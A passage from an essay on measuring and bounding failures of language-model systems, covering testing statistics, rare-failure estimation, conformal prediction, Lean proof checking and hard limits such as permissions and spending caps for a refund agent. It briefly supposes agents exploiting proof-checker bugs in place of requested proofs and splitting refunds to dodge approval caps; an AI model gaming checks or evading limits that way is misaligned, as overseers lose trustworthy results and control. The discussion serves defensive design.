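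Failures can also cluster in time, as they did when Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. Salako and Zhao use a model in which each test depends on the one before. If $x$ is the failure rate and $\lambda$ is the chance that a failure comes straight after another failure, the probability of $n$ clean tests is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

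When $\lambda$ equals $x$, the tests are independent, and a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. That chance rises to 22% if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and to 73% if it is 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so all 299 count as one. Salako and Zhao's method takes an assessor's stated degree of doubt about independence and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

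Tests that differ from real use can be even more misleading. Suppose 2% of real claims include a receipt in a foreign language, the test set has none, and the model gets half of such claims wrong. The true failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit that 2,995 tests without a failure seem to establish. Customers also adapt, so the mix of claims can shift towards ones the system handles badly. For example, if one customer discovers a phrase that gets refunds approved, others may copy it.

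Even a long record of real use can leave out a condition that causes failure. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. A refund system that counts days since delivery could contain the same fault.

Checkers also miss failures. If a checker catches only half of them, 2,995 clean tests support a limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate. If it never catches one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs. Careful checking is also slow. A language model can process 299,572 claims quickly, but a person who spent two minutes checking each verdict would need almost 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The shop could use a second model as the checker, but the two models might make the same mistakes.

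Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, its prompt, its documents or its tools change, and that somebody then has to retest the affected parts. Small changes matter more as the limit gets tighter. The prefix-caching setting that Luv Verma tested turned at least 1.1% of answers from right to wrong, more than ten times a limit of 1 in 1,000. A shop with 100 claims a day would need eight years to collect the 299,572 real claims required for a limit of 1 in 100,000, and by then the provider would probably have retired the model. Evidence for a limit that low has to come from simulated claims, and the shop must then show that they resemble real ones.

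### The 1993 argument about ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem in aircraft control long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that such systems meet their required failure rates. Their example is a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. If it just met that requirement, its first failure would come after about 10 billion hours on average. That is 1.14 million years of running one copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies together.

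They then examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix bugs, fit a trend to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

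The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm independence at such rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failures. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

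Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it on evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of $t$ more clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

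After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. This observer would have to see a billion clean hours before giving even odds to a billion more. An observer who already had strong grounds for confidence would need fewer, but most of the confidence would then come from those grounds rather than from the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask whether a good development method could supply those grounds. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all $n$ of its past uses, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that it will do so again. After five successes, the probability is 86%, far too low for an aircraft. Combining a good method with failure-free tests helps, but not dramatically. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), still call it an open question how to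 combine such evidence in a statistically principled way.

### Replies to the argument

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Aircraft controls don't qualify, because they process about ten inputs a second. A refund system does, since the shop can run thousands of simulated claims at once, and the shop can probably tolerate a failure rate well above one in a billion. A general chatbot is a harder case, because even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 failures over a billion requests.

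Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say their basic message still holds, although cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits that others attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, because how much anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence about it.

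In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini instead ask an easier question, which is how likely a system is to get through a limited future period without an accident. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any testing, that a system is free of dangerous faults. If it then runs for some period without an accident, they can be at least 94% sure that it will also get through a further period five times as long. A system with frequent faults would probably have failed already, and one with extremely rare faults will probably survive the next period too. The remaining risk comes from failure rates between these extremes, and the 94% bound holds even for the worst of them.

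If a shop's model handled 10,000 refund claims without a wrong verdict, that would support 94% confidence that it will handle the next 50,000 without one. But the shop would need good reason to start out 90% confident that the model never returns a wrong verdict, and that belief is rarely justified for a sampled model. Bishop and colleagues also have a version that starts from confidence in a very low failure rate, which fits better. Both versions forecast over a number of claims rather than a length of time, so a growing shop will reach the end of the forecast sooner.

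Daniels and Tudor object to the whole statistical approach. They argue that software doesn't wear out as hardware does, and that its chance of failure is seldom the same from one run to the next. A program with a faulty counter might work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. The objection is partly right for language models, because an agent's memory, the date and the documents it retrieves can all change its failure rate. But sampling adds real randomness, so a model can get the same claim right nine times and wrong the tenth with nothing else changed. It makes sense to ask how often that happens. Faults like the counter's are a reason to test from many starting states, but they don't seem to rule out counting failures altogether.

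### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

If failures are concentrated in a small part of the input range, testing that part more heavily can save a lot of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (May 2026) use this idea in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three fairly small models whose failure rates on many of these problems were well below 1%.

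On a problem about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the given fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a recipe with one cup of water in its ratio, because the model kept converting cups into teaspoons when the problem didn't ask for it. The number 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on a problem where it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

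Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the model was wrong after a majority vote over several answers. Voting removes most occasional errors but doesn't correct mistakes the model usually makes. Suppose the refund system chooses between two verdicts and votes over five independent runs. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If a particular kind of receipt makes each run wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

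Importance sampling takes advantage of this clustering. The tester deliberately draws too many of the difficult inputs, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If $P(z)$ is the probability of input $z$ in normal use and $Q(z)$ is its probability in the test, a failure on $z$ gets the weight $w = P(z)/Q(z)$. With $m$ failures in $N$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}{N}$$

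where $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the weights of the failures.

Suppose 1% of refund claims have a blurred receipt, and the system gets 5% of these wrong and all others right. Its failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would probably show no failures or one. If the tester instead uses blurred receipts in half of the 1,000 test claims, about 25 will fail. Blurred receipts are 50 times as common in the test as in real life, so each failure counts as 0.02. The 25 failures therefore count as 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0005, the correct rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 51,000 claims to be equally precise.

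A tester usually doesn't know in advance which inputs are difficult. Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method. The program first draws every name and number evenly and records which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values somewhat more often in the next round, and continues this way for ten rounds. For the final estimate, ordinary draws make up between 10% and 50% of the sample. This keeps every input possible and stops any single failure from getting an enormous weight.

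The method did best for Gemini on one problem with 16 votes, where it needed 156 times fewer tests than ordinary sampling for the same precision. On the same problem, it needed 2.75 times fewer with eight votes and about as many tests as ordinary sampling with four. The largest reduction was 17 times for Qwen and just under 7 times for gpt-oss, and many results were only two or three times better than ordinary sampling. The method helps most when failures are rare and concentrated, and voting makes them rarer and more concentrated.

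The savings may also be harder to get outside the experiment. Kim and colleagues reported only settings whose confidence intervals were accurate when checked against a reference from far more data, and a shop with a small budget couldn't make that check. The shop would also have to sort its claims by kind and know how common each kind is. If it assumes blurred receipts make up 1% of real claims and they make up 3%, its estimate is a third of what it should be.

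The measurements show differences between models that ordinary tests would rate as equal. On one problem, with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 0.033% and Qwen 0.061%. All three were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed more than twice as often as gpt-oss.

### Making a rare failure common and working back

Importance sampling over inputs is a way to find difficult requests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) instead describes a method for estimating how often a model fails on one particular request after training has made that failure rare.

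In their main example, Reichherzer and colleagues ask a model to write one line of code that compares two secret passwords. The safe version takes the same time whatever the passwords are. A plain equality test fails the task because its running time can leak information about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B, training it further to write the safe version. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically failed in 2,000 attempts, so direct testing could not show whether the training had helped.

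*Amplify.* Fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next token. The method reverses that change and continues in the same direction:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities from the original and fine-tuned models, and $Z_\alpha$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give an artificial model that fails more often than either. If the choice depended on a single token, and fine-tuning had reduced the probability of the unsafe option from 1% to 0.01%, one step in the opposite direction, to $\alpha = 1$, would raise it to about 50%.

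*Locate.* As $\alpha$ rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to increase roughly linearly, then flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%. The best place to measure is near the top of the straight part, where failures are common but the slope still describes the trend at lower values of $\alpha$. To find it, the software generates texts at many values of $\alpha$ and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's, which doesn't require anyone to check whether the texts are safe.

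*Estimate.* The tester now generates about 1,000 texts at the chosen value, $\alpha^*$, and checks each one. In the password example, $\alpha^*$ was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 texts failed, a rate of 12%. For each failed text, the software calculates how fast its log probability grows with $\alpha$. The average of these growth rates, $\hat{s}$, is the slope of the line, and the tester follows it down to the target value $\beta$:

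$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(\alpha^*)\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\,\hat{s}}$$

If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model, at $\beta = -1$, would be 0.12 × $e^{-8.25}$, or about 3 in 100,000. The long extrapolation makes this estimate sensitive to small errors. With a slope of 1.4, it would be 1.7 times as high.

The same batch also provides an importance-sampling estimate, which weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the amplified one. The estimate doesn't require a straight line, but the amplified model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the target model.

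Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, and was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. When the amplified model rarely produced the target's kind of failure, importance sampling did worse, with one estimate about 77 times too low.

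This is good evidence that the method gives the right order of magnitude for the failures tested. But all of them came from one model and short pieces of code, on fixed prompts, and the comparison covered only rates high enough to produce at least five failures in a direct count. An estimate of one in a billion would depend entirely on the line staying straight at rates nobody has checked. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both models, so developers and others with access to the weights can use it, but a shop that rents its model can't.

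### Conformal prediction

An organization may care less about the overall failure rate than about which verdicts to leave undecided. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, and the tester chooses in advance how often that set may exclude the correct one.

Suppose the shop has 99 past claims with known correct verdicts and accepts a 10% error rate. For each claim, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict and subtracts it from one. The result is the claim's score, which is high when the model considered the correct verdict unlikely. (If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the shop can use the share of repeated runs that gave each verdict.) The shop then sorts the scores and uses the one at position

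$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of past claims and $\alpha$ now stands for the accepted error rate. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new claim, the set includes every verdict whose score is no higher.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.20. The verdicts for the kettle have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the set contains both "refuse" and "approve", and the shop could send the claim to staff. If the threshold is 0.70, the minimum probability is 0.30 and only "refuse" remains.

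The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model produces larger sets. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct verdict.

But the 90% is an average over claims. Suppose nine claims in ten are in fluent English, and their sets contain the correct verdict 95% of the time. The sets for the other tenth could contain it only 45% of the time, and the average would still be 90%. The shop can calculate a separate threshold for each group if it has enough past claims from each and knows which groups to separate.

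The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to claims where the set contains a single verdict. If half the claims get larger sets that always include the correct answer, the single verdicts in the other half could be wrong 20% of the time. The shop would be most likely to process those single-verdict claims without a person.

The guarantee is also an average over possible samples of 99 past claims. With a sample this small, the long-run success rate for any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The shop needs at least 999 past claims to limit the error rate to 1 in 1,000 and still leave anything out of the set, and at least 99,999 to limit it to 1 in 100,000.

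### Failures nobody defined

A limit on the failure rate doesn't limit how serious each failure is. The one mistake in a thousand could be wrongly refusing a refund for a kettle or paying £10,000 to the wrong person, so the shop also needs to limit the harm a single failure can do.

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways a system could fail, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI, covering faults in the model and its data, in the agent's sequence of steps, in its compliance with rules, and in how several agents work together. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have broken. The refund system could likewise retrieve last year's returns policy and present it as current.

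The shop can use such a list to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often each failure occurs. Incident reports don't show this frequency either, because they rarely include how many times people used the system without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use the reports to classify causes rather than to calculate rates.

Neither approach covers a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose the shop defines failure as a wrong verdict and checks 299,572 letters without finding one. If 300 of those letters revealed another customer's address, the shop would still count no failures. The list of failure modes would miss these leaks too, because whoever wrote it had not thought of them. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, since its error rate covers only the verdicts.

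The shop can reduce this problem by asking someone to read a random sample of letters without a checklist and report anything objectionable. If they read 299 letters and object to none, the shop can put a limit of 1 in 100 on the rate of any problem this reader would have noticed, whether or not anybody had listed it. But some problems don't show up in a single letter. If the system refuses more claims from certain postcodes, each letter may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them.

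## Checking outputs and limiting actions

A shop can rely on a model without knowing its failure rate if something else catches the failures. A separate checker examines each answer the model proposes, and the shop uses only those that pass. For example, ordinary software could compare the dates in the kettle claim with the returns policy and block any letter that miscounts the days. How the model arrived at the letter then matters much less. But the shop now has to trust the checker and be sure that it applies the rule the shop intended.

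This approach works best in mathematics, because a program can check every step of a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents the proof assistant Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every mathematical result.

### What Lean's kernel verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. People and AI systems can find a proof by any method, but it counts only once it has passed the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component at Lean's centre. The kernel checks that a finished proof establishes exactly the given statement under Lean's rules.

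Suppose *h* is a rule that turns any proof that a claim came within 30 days into a proof that the shop owes a refund, and *p* is a proof that the kettle claim came within 30 days. Applying *h* to *p* proves that the shop owes a refund. The kernel checks that *p* proves what *h* requires. If *p* proves only that the claim came within 36 days, the kernel rejects the combination. The check is the same whether a person wrote the proof or a model sampled it at temperature 2. But the kernel can't check whether the kettle arrived on the date given in *p*.

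The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements declared true without proof. A careless or dishonest author could declare "the shop owes a refund" as an axiom instead of proving it, so a reader has to use Lean to check which axioms a theorem depends on. Other assumptions may appear only in the accompanying text. The Ethereum Foundation lists several in a review of proofs about SP1, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor and produces proofs that it ran correctly. One is that the proofs rely on an accurate translation of the official RISC-V specification.

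### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

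The withdrawals therefore don't show that Lean failed, but they are hardly evidence in its favour, because all three stem from a single error that would have been in the manuscripts without code about 55% of the time by chance.

The Xena Project wants readers to ask four questions about Lean code written by AI: whether the code matches the text, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists these questions and reports how a small website applied them to its own 26 files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

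The Xena Project shows how such a gap can arise, using a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero gives $0 + 0 = 0$, so the statement as written is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

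That mistake is fairly safe, since no proof of the false version would pass. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had added a condition that no numbers can meet, such as $a$ being both above and below 5, the theorem would not apply to any numbers, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

The more common gap in OpenAI's release is that the code covers only part of a paper. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Paper 194, for instance, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code stops at Corollary 5.4.

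A person who knows Lean can usually compare the code with the paper quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Checking the statement of the theorem means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Compiling a proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same writer ran out of memory compiling it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores.

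An AI system can also change the argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem by a different argument. But checking it doesn't support the written proof, which most mathematicians will read and build on.

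Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text perfectly, but a mathematician can still read a particular statement and confirm that it is the intended one.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it.

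*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel never inspected one expression in the proof, and a week-old copy of Nanoda inspected that expression but missed the fault. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after the bug report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, thinks independent checking brings too little benefit for the memory it uses, and knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that a kernel had passed. The Collatz proof was nearly such a case. Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, so an up-to-date copy would apparently have rejected the proof.

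Lean has since added four more kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover compiler bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to write a second version in another programming language, since the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

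Software around the kernel can also mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean's handling of text that put check marks beside a nonsense proof of the theorem. Anyone relying on the screen would have thought the proof was sound, although the kernel's logic wasn't at fault. AI agents might look for such bugs instead of writing the requested proofs, though Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted.

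### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test cannot try every input, since there are $2^{8192}$ different one-kilobyte files.

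EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs cover each program as compiled for a RISC-V chip and run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

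If the shop's software for opening photos were among these libraries, the proof would cover the kettle photo and every other photo of that size. The proof wouldn't show that the software displays the right colours, or that it is safe when compiled for a different chip or called in ways the test program doesn't call it. But within its scope, the proof is much stronger than any number of passed tests, because it leaves no failure rate to estimate.

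*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read those lines, because Lean's kernel checks them. But people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip behaves, because an error there could make a valid proof irrelevant.

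Such errors can be common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. They found that the specification arguably contradicted the description or its test cases in 80 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Many specifications were so loose that a faulty program could be proved to satisfy them. These are short exercises from a research benchmark, and a specification for Signal presumably gets more attention. Still, a reader who sees "formally verified" should ask who compared the specification with what people wanted.

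CLEVER also rejected acceptable specifications, because it requires a proof that each new specification is equivalent to the official one. Over two runs, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 77 of the 80 problems whose official specification was sound, but only 61 passed. Most of the others were based on a different but equally defensible reading of the English description.

### Tests, look-ups and model judges

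Most outputs don't come with a proof, so people use weaker checks. For software, the most common are automated tests. Other researchers had earlier checked CLEVER's specifications with property-based testing, which generates many inputs and looks for any that break a rule. They flagged 18 problems. Even if all 18 were among the 80 faulty specifications that the later audit found, the tests missed at least 62 of the 80, or 77.5%. Tests of ordinary programs may do better or worse, but a pass shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested.

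Database look-ups take little effort and give exact results, but they often check something narrower than what matters. The AI Incident Database describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Five answers cited retracted papers, and only three of the answers advised caution. A look-up that checked only whether the cited papers exist would have passed all five.

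Five cases are too few to give a rate, but Onweller and colleagues' figures for web citations allow a rough estimate. For each proprietary model, at most 6% of links were dead and at least 23% of claims were unsupported. A look-up that tested only whether the link worked would therefore have passed at least 74% of the unsupported claims. In the refund system, a look-up can likewise confirm that the order number exists even if the order was for a different product from the one being refunded.

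A second language model can judge things that no database contains, such as whether a letter answers the customer's question. In Dai and colleagues' test with altered agent records, the more lenient of two models passed 51% of the altered records and the stricter one 15%, while groups of three people passed 63%. These rates come from one task and could be quite different for refund letters, so the shop has to measure its judge's rates on letters whose faults it already knows.

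### How wrong passes affect the final error rate

Suppose the refund system writes 1,000 letters and 100 of them are bad. If a checker passes 5% of the bad letters and all the good ones, the shop sends 905 letters, of which 5 are bad. That is about 0.55%, down from 10%. In general, if a share $b$ of outputs is bad, and the checker passes a share $f$ of the bad outputs and $g$ of the good ones, then

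$$\text{bad share of accepted outputs} = \frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)g}$$

The table applies this formula to the rates from Dai and colleagues' test and from the property-based tests, assuming in each row that 10% of outputs are bad. For the property-based tests, it also assumes the best case, in which every flag was correct.

| Checker | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs passed | Outputs accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
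|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 100% | 90.5% | 0.55% |
| Stricter model judge | 15% | 58% | 53.7% | 2.8% |
| More lenient model judge | 51% | 95% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Three human readers | 63% | 90% | 87.3% | 7.2% |
| Property-based tests | 77.5% | 100% | 97.8% | 7.9% |

The stricter judge results in a much lower error rate than the lenient one, but it sends back nearly half of the letters for someone to deal with, and most of those letters are fine.

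The result also depends on the model being checked. If an update raises the share of bad letters from 10% to 30%, the checker in the first row lets through 15 bad letters along with 700 good ones, and the error rate rises to 2.1% even though the checker hasn't changed.

Retrying rejected letters can undo much of the benefit of checking them. Suppose the model always gets the same 10% of claims wrong and the rest right, and the shop lets it rewrite a rejected letter until one passes, up to 20 attempts. If each wrong letter has an independent 5% chance of passing, 64% of the wrong verdicts eventually pass, and the error rate among accepted letters is 6.7% instead of the 0.55% it would be without retries. The shop can avoid this by sending a claim to staff after one or two rejections.

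A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent checkers that each pass 5% of bad letters would together pass 0.25%, lowering the final rate to about 0.03%. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same letters, the rate stays at 0.55%.

### Tasks without a good checker

When a customer claims a refund for a broken kettle, software can verify the delivery date, the price and the refund policy, but it can't establish whether the kettle failed in normal use or because somebody dropped it. There is no record to look up, and a photo may fit either explanation.

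Software checks have similar gaps. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how a program should work. For example, a shop's software might let one customer cancel another's order. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A model can suggest that a rule exists and that the program breaks it, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule was intended.

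Summaries are hard to check for omissions, because every sentence can be accurate while the most important fact is missing. A forecast can be checked only after the event, and legal or medical advice may never be clearly proved right or wrong. In these cases, the shop or hospital can ask a second model or an expert to review the output. But without known correct answers, it can't measure how many bad outputs the reviewer passes, so it can't do the calculation above.

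### Hard limits on actions

When no checker is good enough, the operator can still restrict the actions a wrong output can trigger. Ordinary software that the model can't change has to enforce this limit, because an instruction in the prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely.

Restricting permissions is usually the easiest way to limit what an agent can do. The refund agent needs to send only an order number and a decision. The payment software can then take the price from the order and refund the card that the customer used, so the agent can't pay £10,000 to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's message is. If the agent can read only the disputed order, it also can't put another customer's address in a letter.

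A spending cap limits the total loss. With a cap of £2,000 a day, and staff who would notice a runaway system within three days, the most the shop can lose is £6,000. This limit holds for any model and any failure rate, without the assumptions behind a statistical bound. But if honest claims come to £5,000 on a busy day after Christmas, £3,000 of them have to wait. Someone could also use up the cap with false claims before honest customers are paid.

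Spending caps are easy to get wrong. If refunds above £100 need approval but the software checks each payment separately, an agent could avoid approval by splitting a £400 refund into four payments of £100. If ten copies of the agent check a daily cap at the same moment, when £100 remains, each could pay out £100 and together they would exceed the cap by £900. The software should therefore add up the refunds on each order and reserve the money before paying. A limiter like this is a short program with a clear rule, so it is much better suited to formal proof than the model is.

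Reversible steps give staff time to correct a mistake. Nobody can unsend a letter, but the shop can hold each one for a day and let staff cancel it. The delay helps only if somebody checks the letters for errors. If staff read one letter in twenty, they will see about 5% of those with errors.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and a reviewer who sees only the finished letter can judge little beyond its tone. The employee needs to see the receipt and the order as well to catch a wrong date. Reviewing 100 claims a day at two minutes each would take more than three hours, so a shop might require approval only for expensive items.

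Many small errors can stay within all of these limits. If some customers paid a discounted price but the payment software uses the full price, the shop might overpay by an average of £3 on 100 refunds a day. That is £300 a day, far below the cap, but £109,500 a year. To notice the error, the shop has to compare total refunds with total payments for the same orders.

Wrongful refusals get through even more easily, because the limits so far protect only the shop's money. A system that refused every claim would never reach a spending cap, misuse a permission or need approval for an expensive refund. To protect customers like the one with the kettle, the shop could let the model approve claims by itself but require an employee to confirm each refusal. If there are 30 refusals a day and each takes five minutes to review, that is two and a half hours of work a day. Letting refused customers appeal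 to a person would take less staff time, but it wouldn't help those who believe the refusal letter and give up.

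## Outside audits

The shop runs all of these safeguards itself. The customer has only the shop's word that an employee checks each refusal, and the shop has little financial reason to look hard for refusals it should not have made. An outside audit gives the customer a finding from someone other than the shop. The audit's value depends on who chose the cases, what the auditor could see and who could edit the report.

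### The steps of an audit

A consumer ombudsman auditing the refund system would first need a claim precise enough to test, such as "fewer than 1% of the refusals sent in March were wrong", and a standard that defines "wrong". The standard would be the returns policy in force in March and consumer law.

Next, the ombudsman needs access to the receipts, photos and letters, and to a list of every refusal, taken from the email server rather than the shop's own log. The ombudsman then draws the sample at random, because the shop could leave out awkward cases if it made the selection.

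Two experienced people decide each sampled claim without seeing the system's verdict, which might sway them. Suppose they review 300 refusals and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%, so the shop's claim about its error rate fails. If they find only 5 wrong, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4%, and the ombudsman can neither confirm nor reject the shop's claim. The published report should include that finding and list anything the shop withheld.

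A few months later the ombudsman draws a new sample. Retesting the original cases would show only that the shop had corrected those cases.

According to Verma and colleagues, documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and information about the model make outside audits possible. Companies often treat such documentation as optional and time-consuming, and some cite trade secrets to keep auditors out. Auditors have little legal protection if a company sues them over access to information. Even the EU's AI Act requires an outside assessment only for certain high-risk systems and lets many other providers assess themselves.

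### What each kind of access can support

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system refuses more claims from one postcode than from another when everything else is equal | Whether staff really review refusals |
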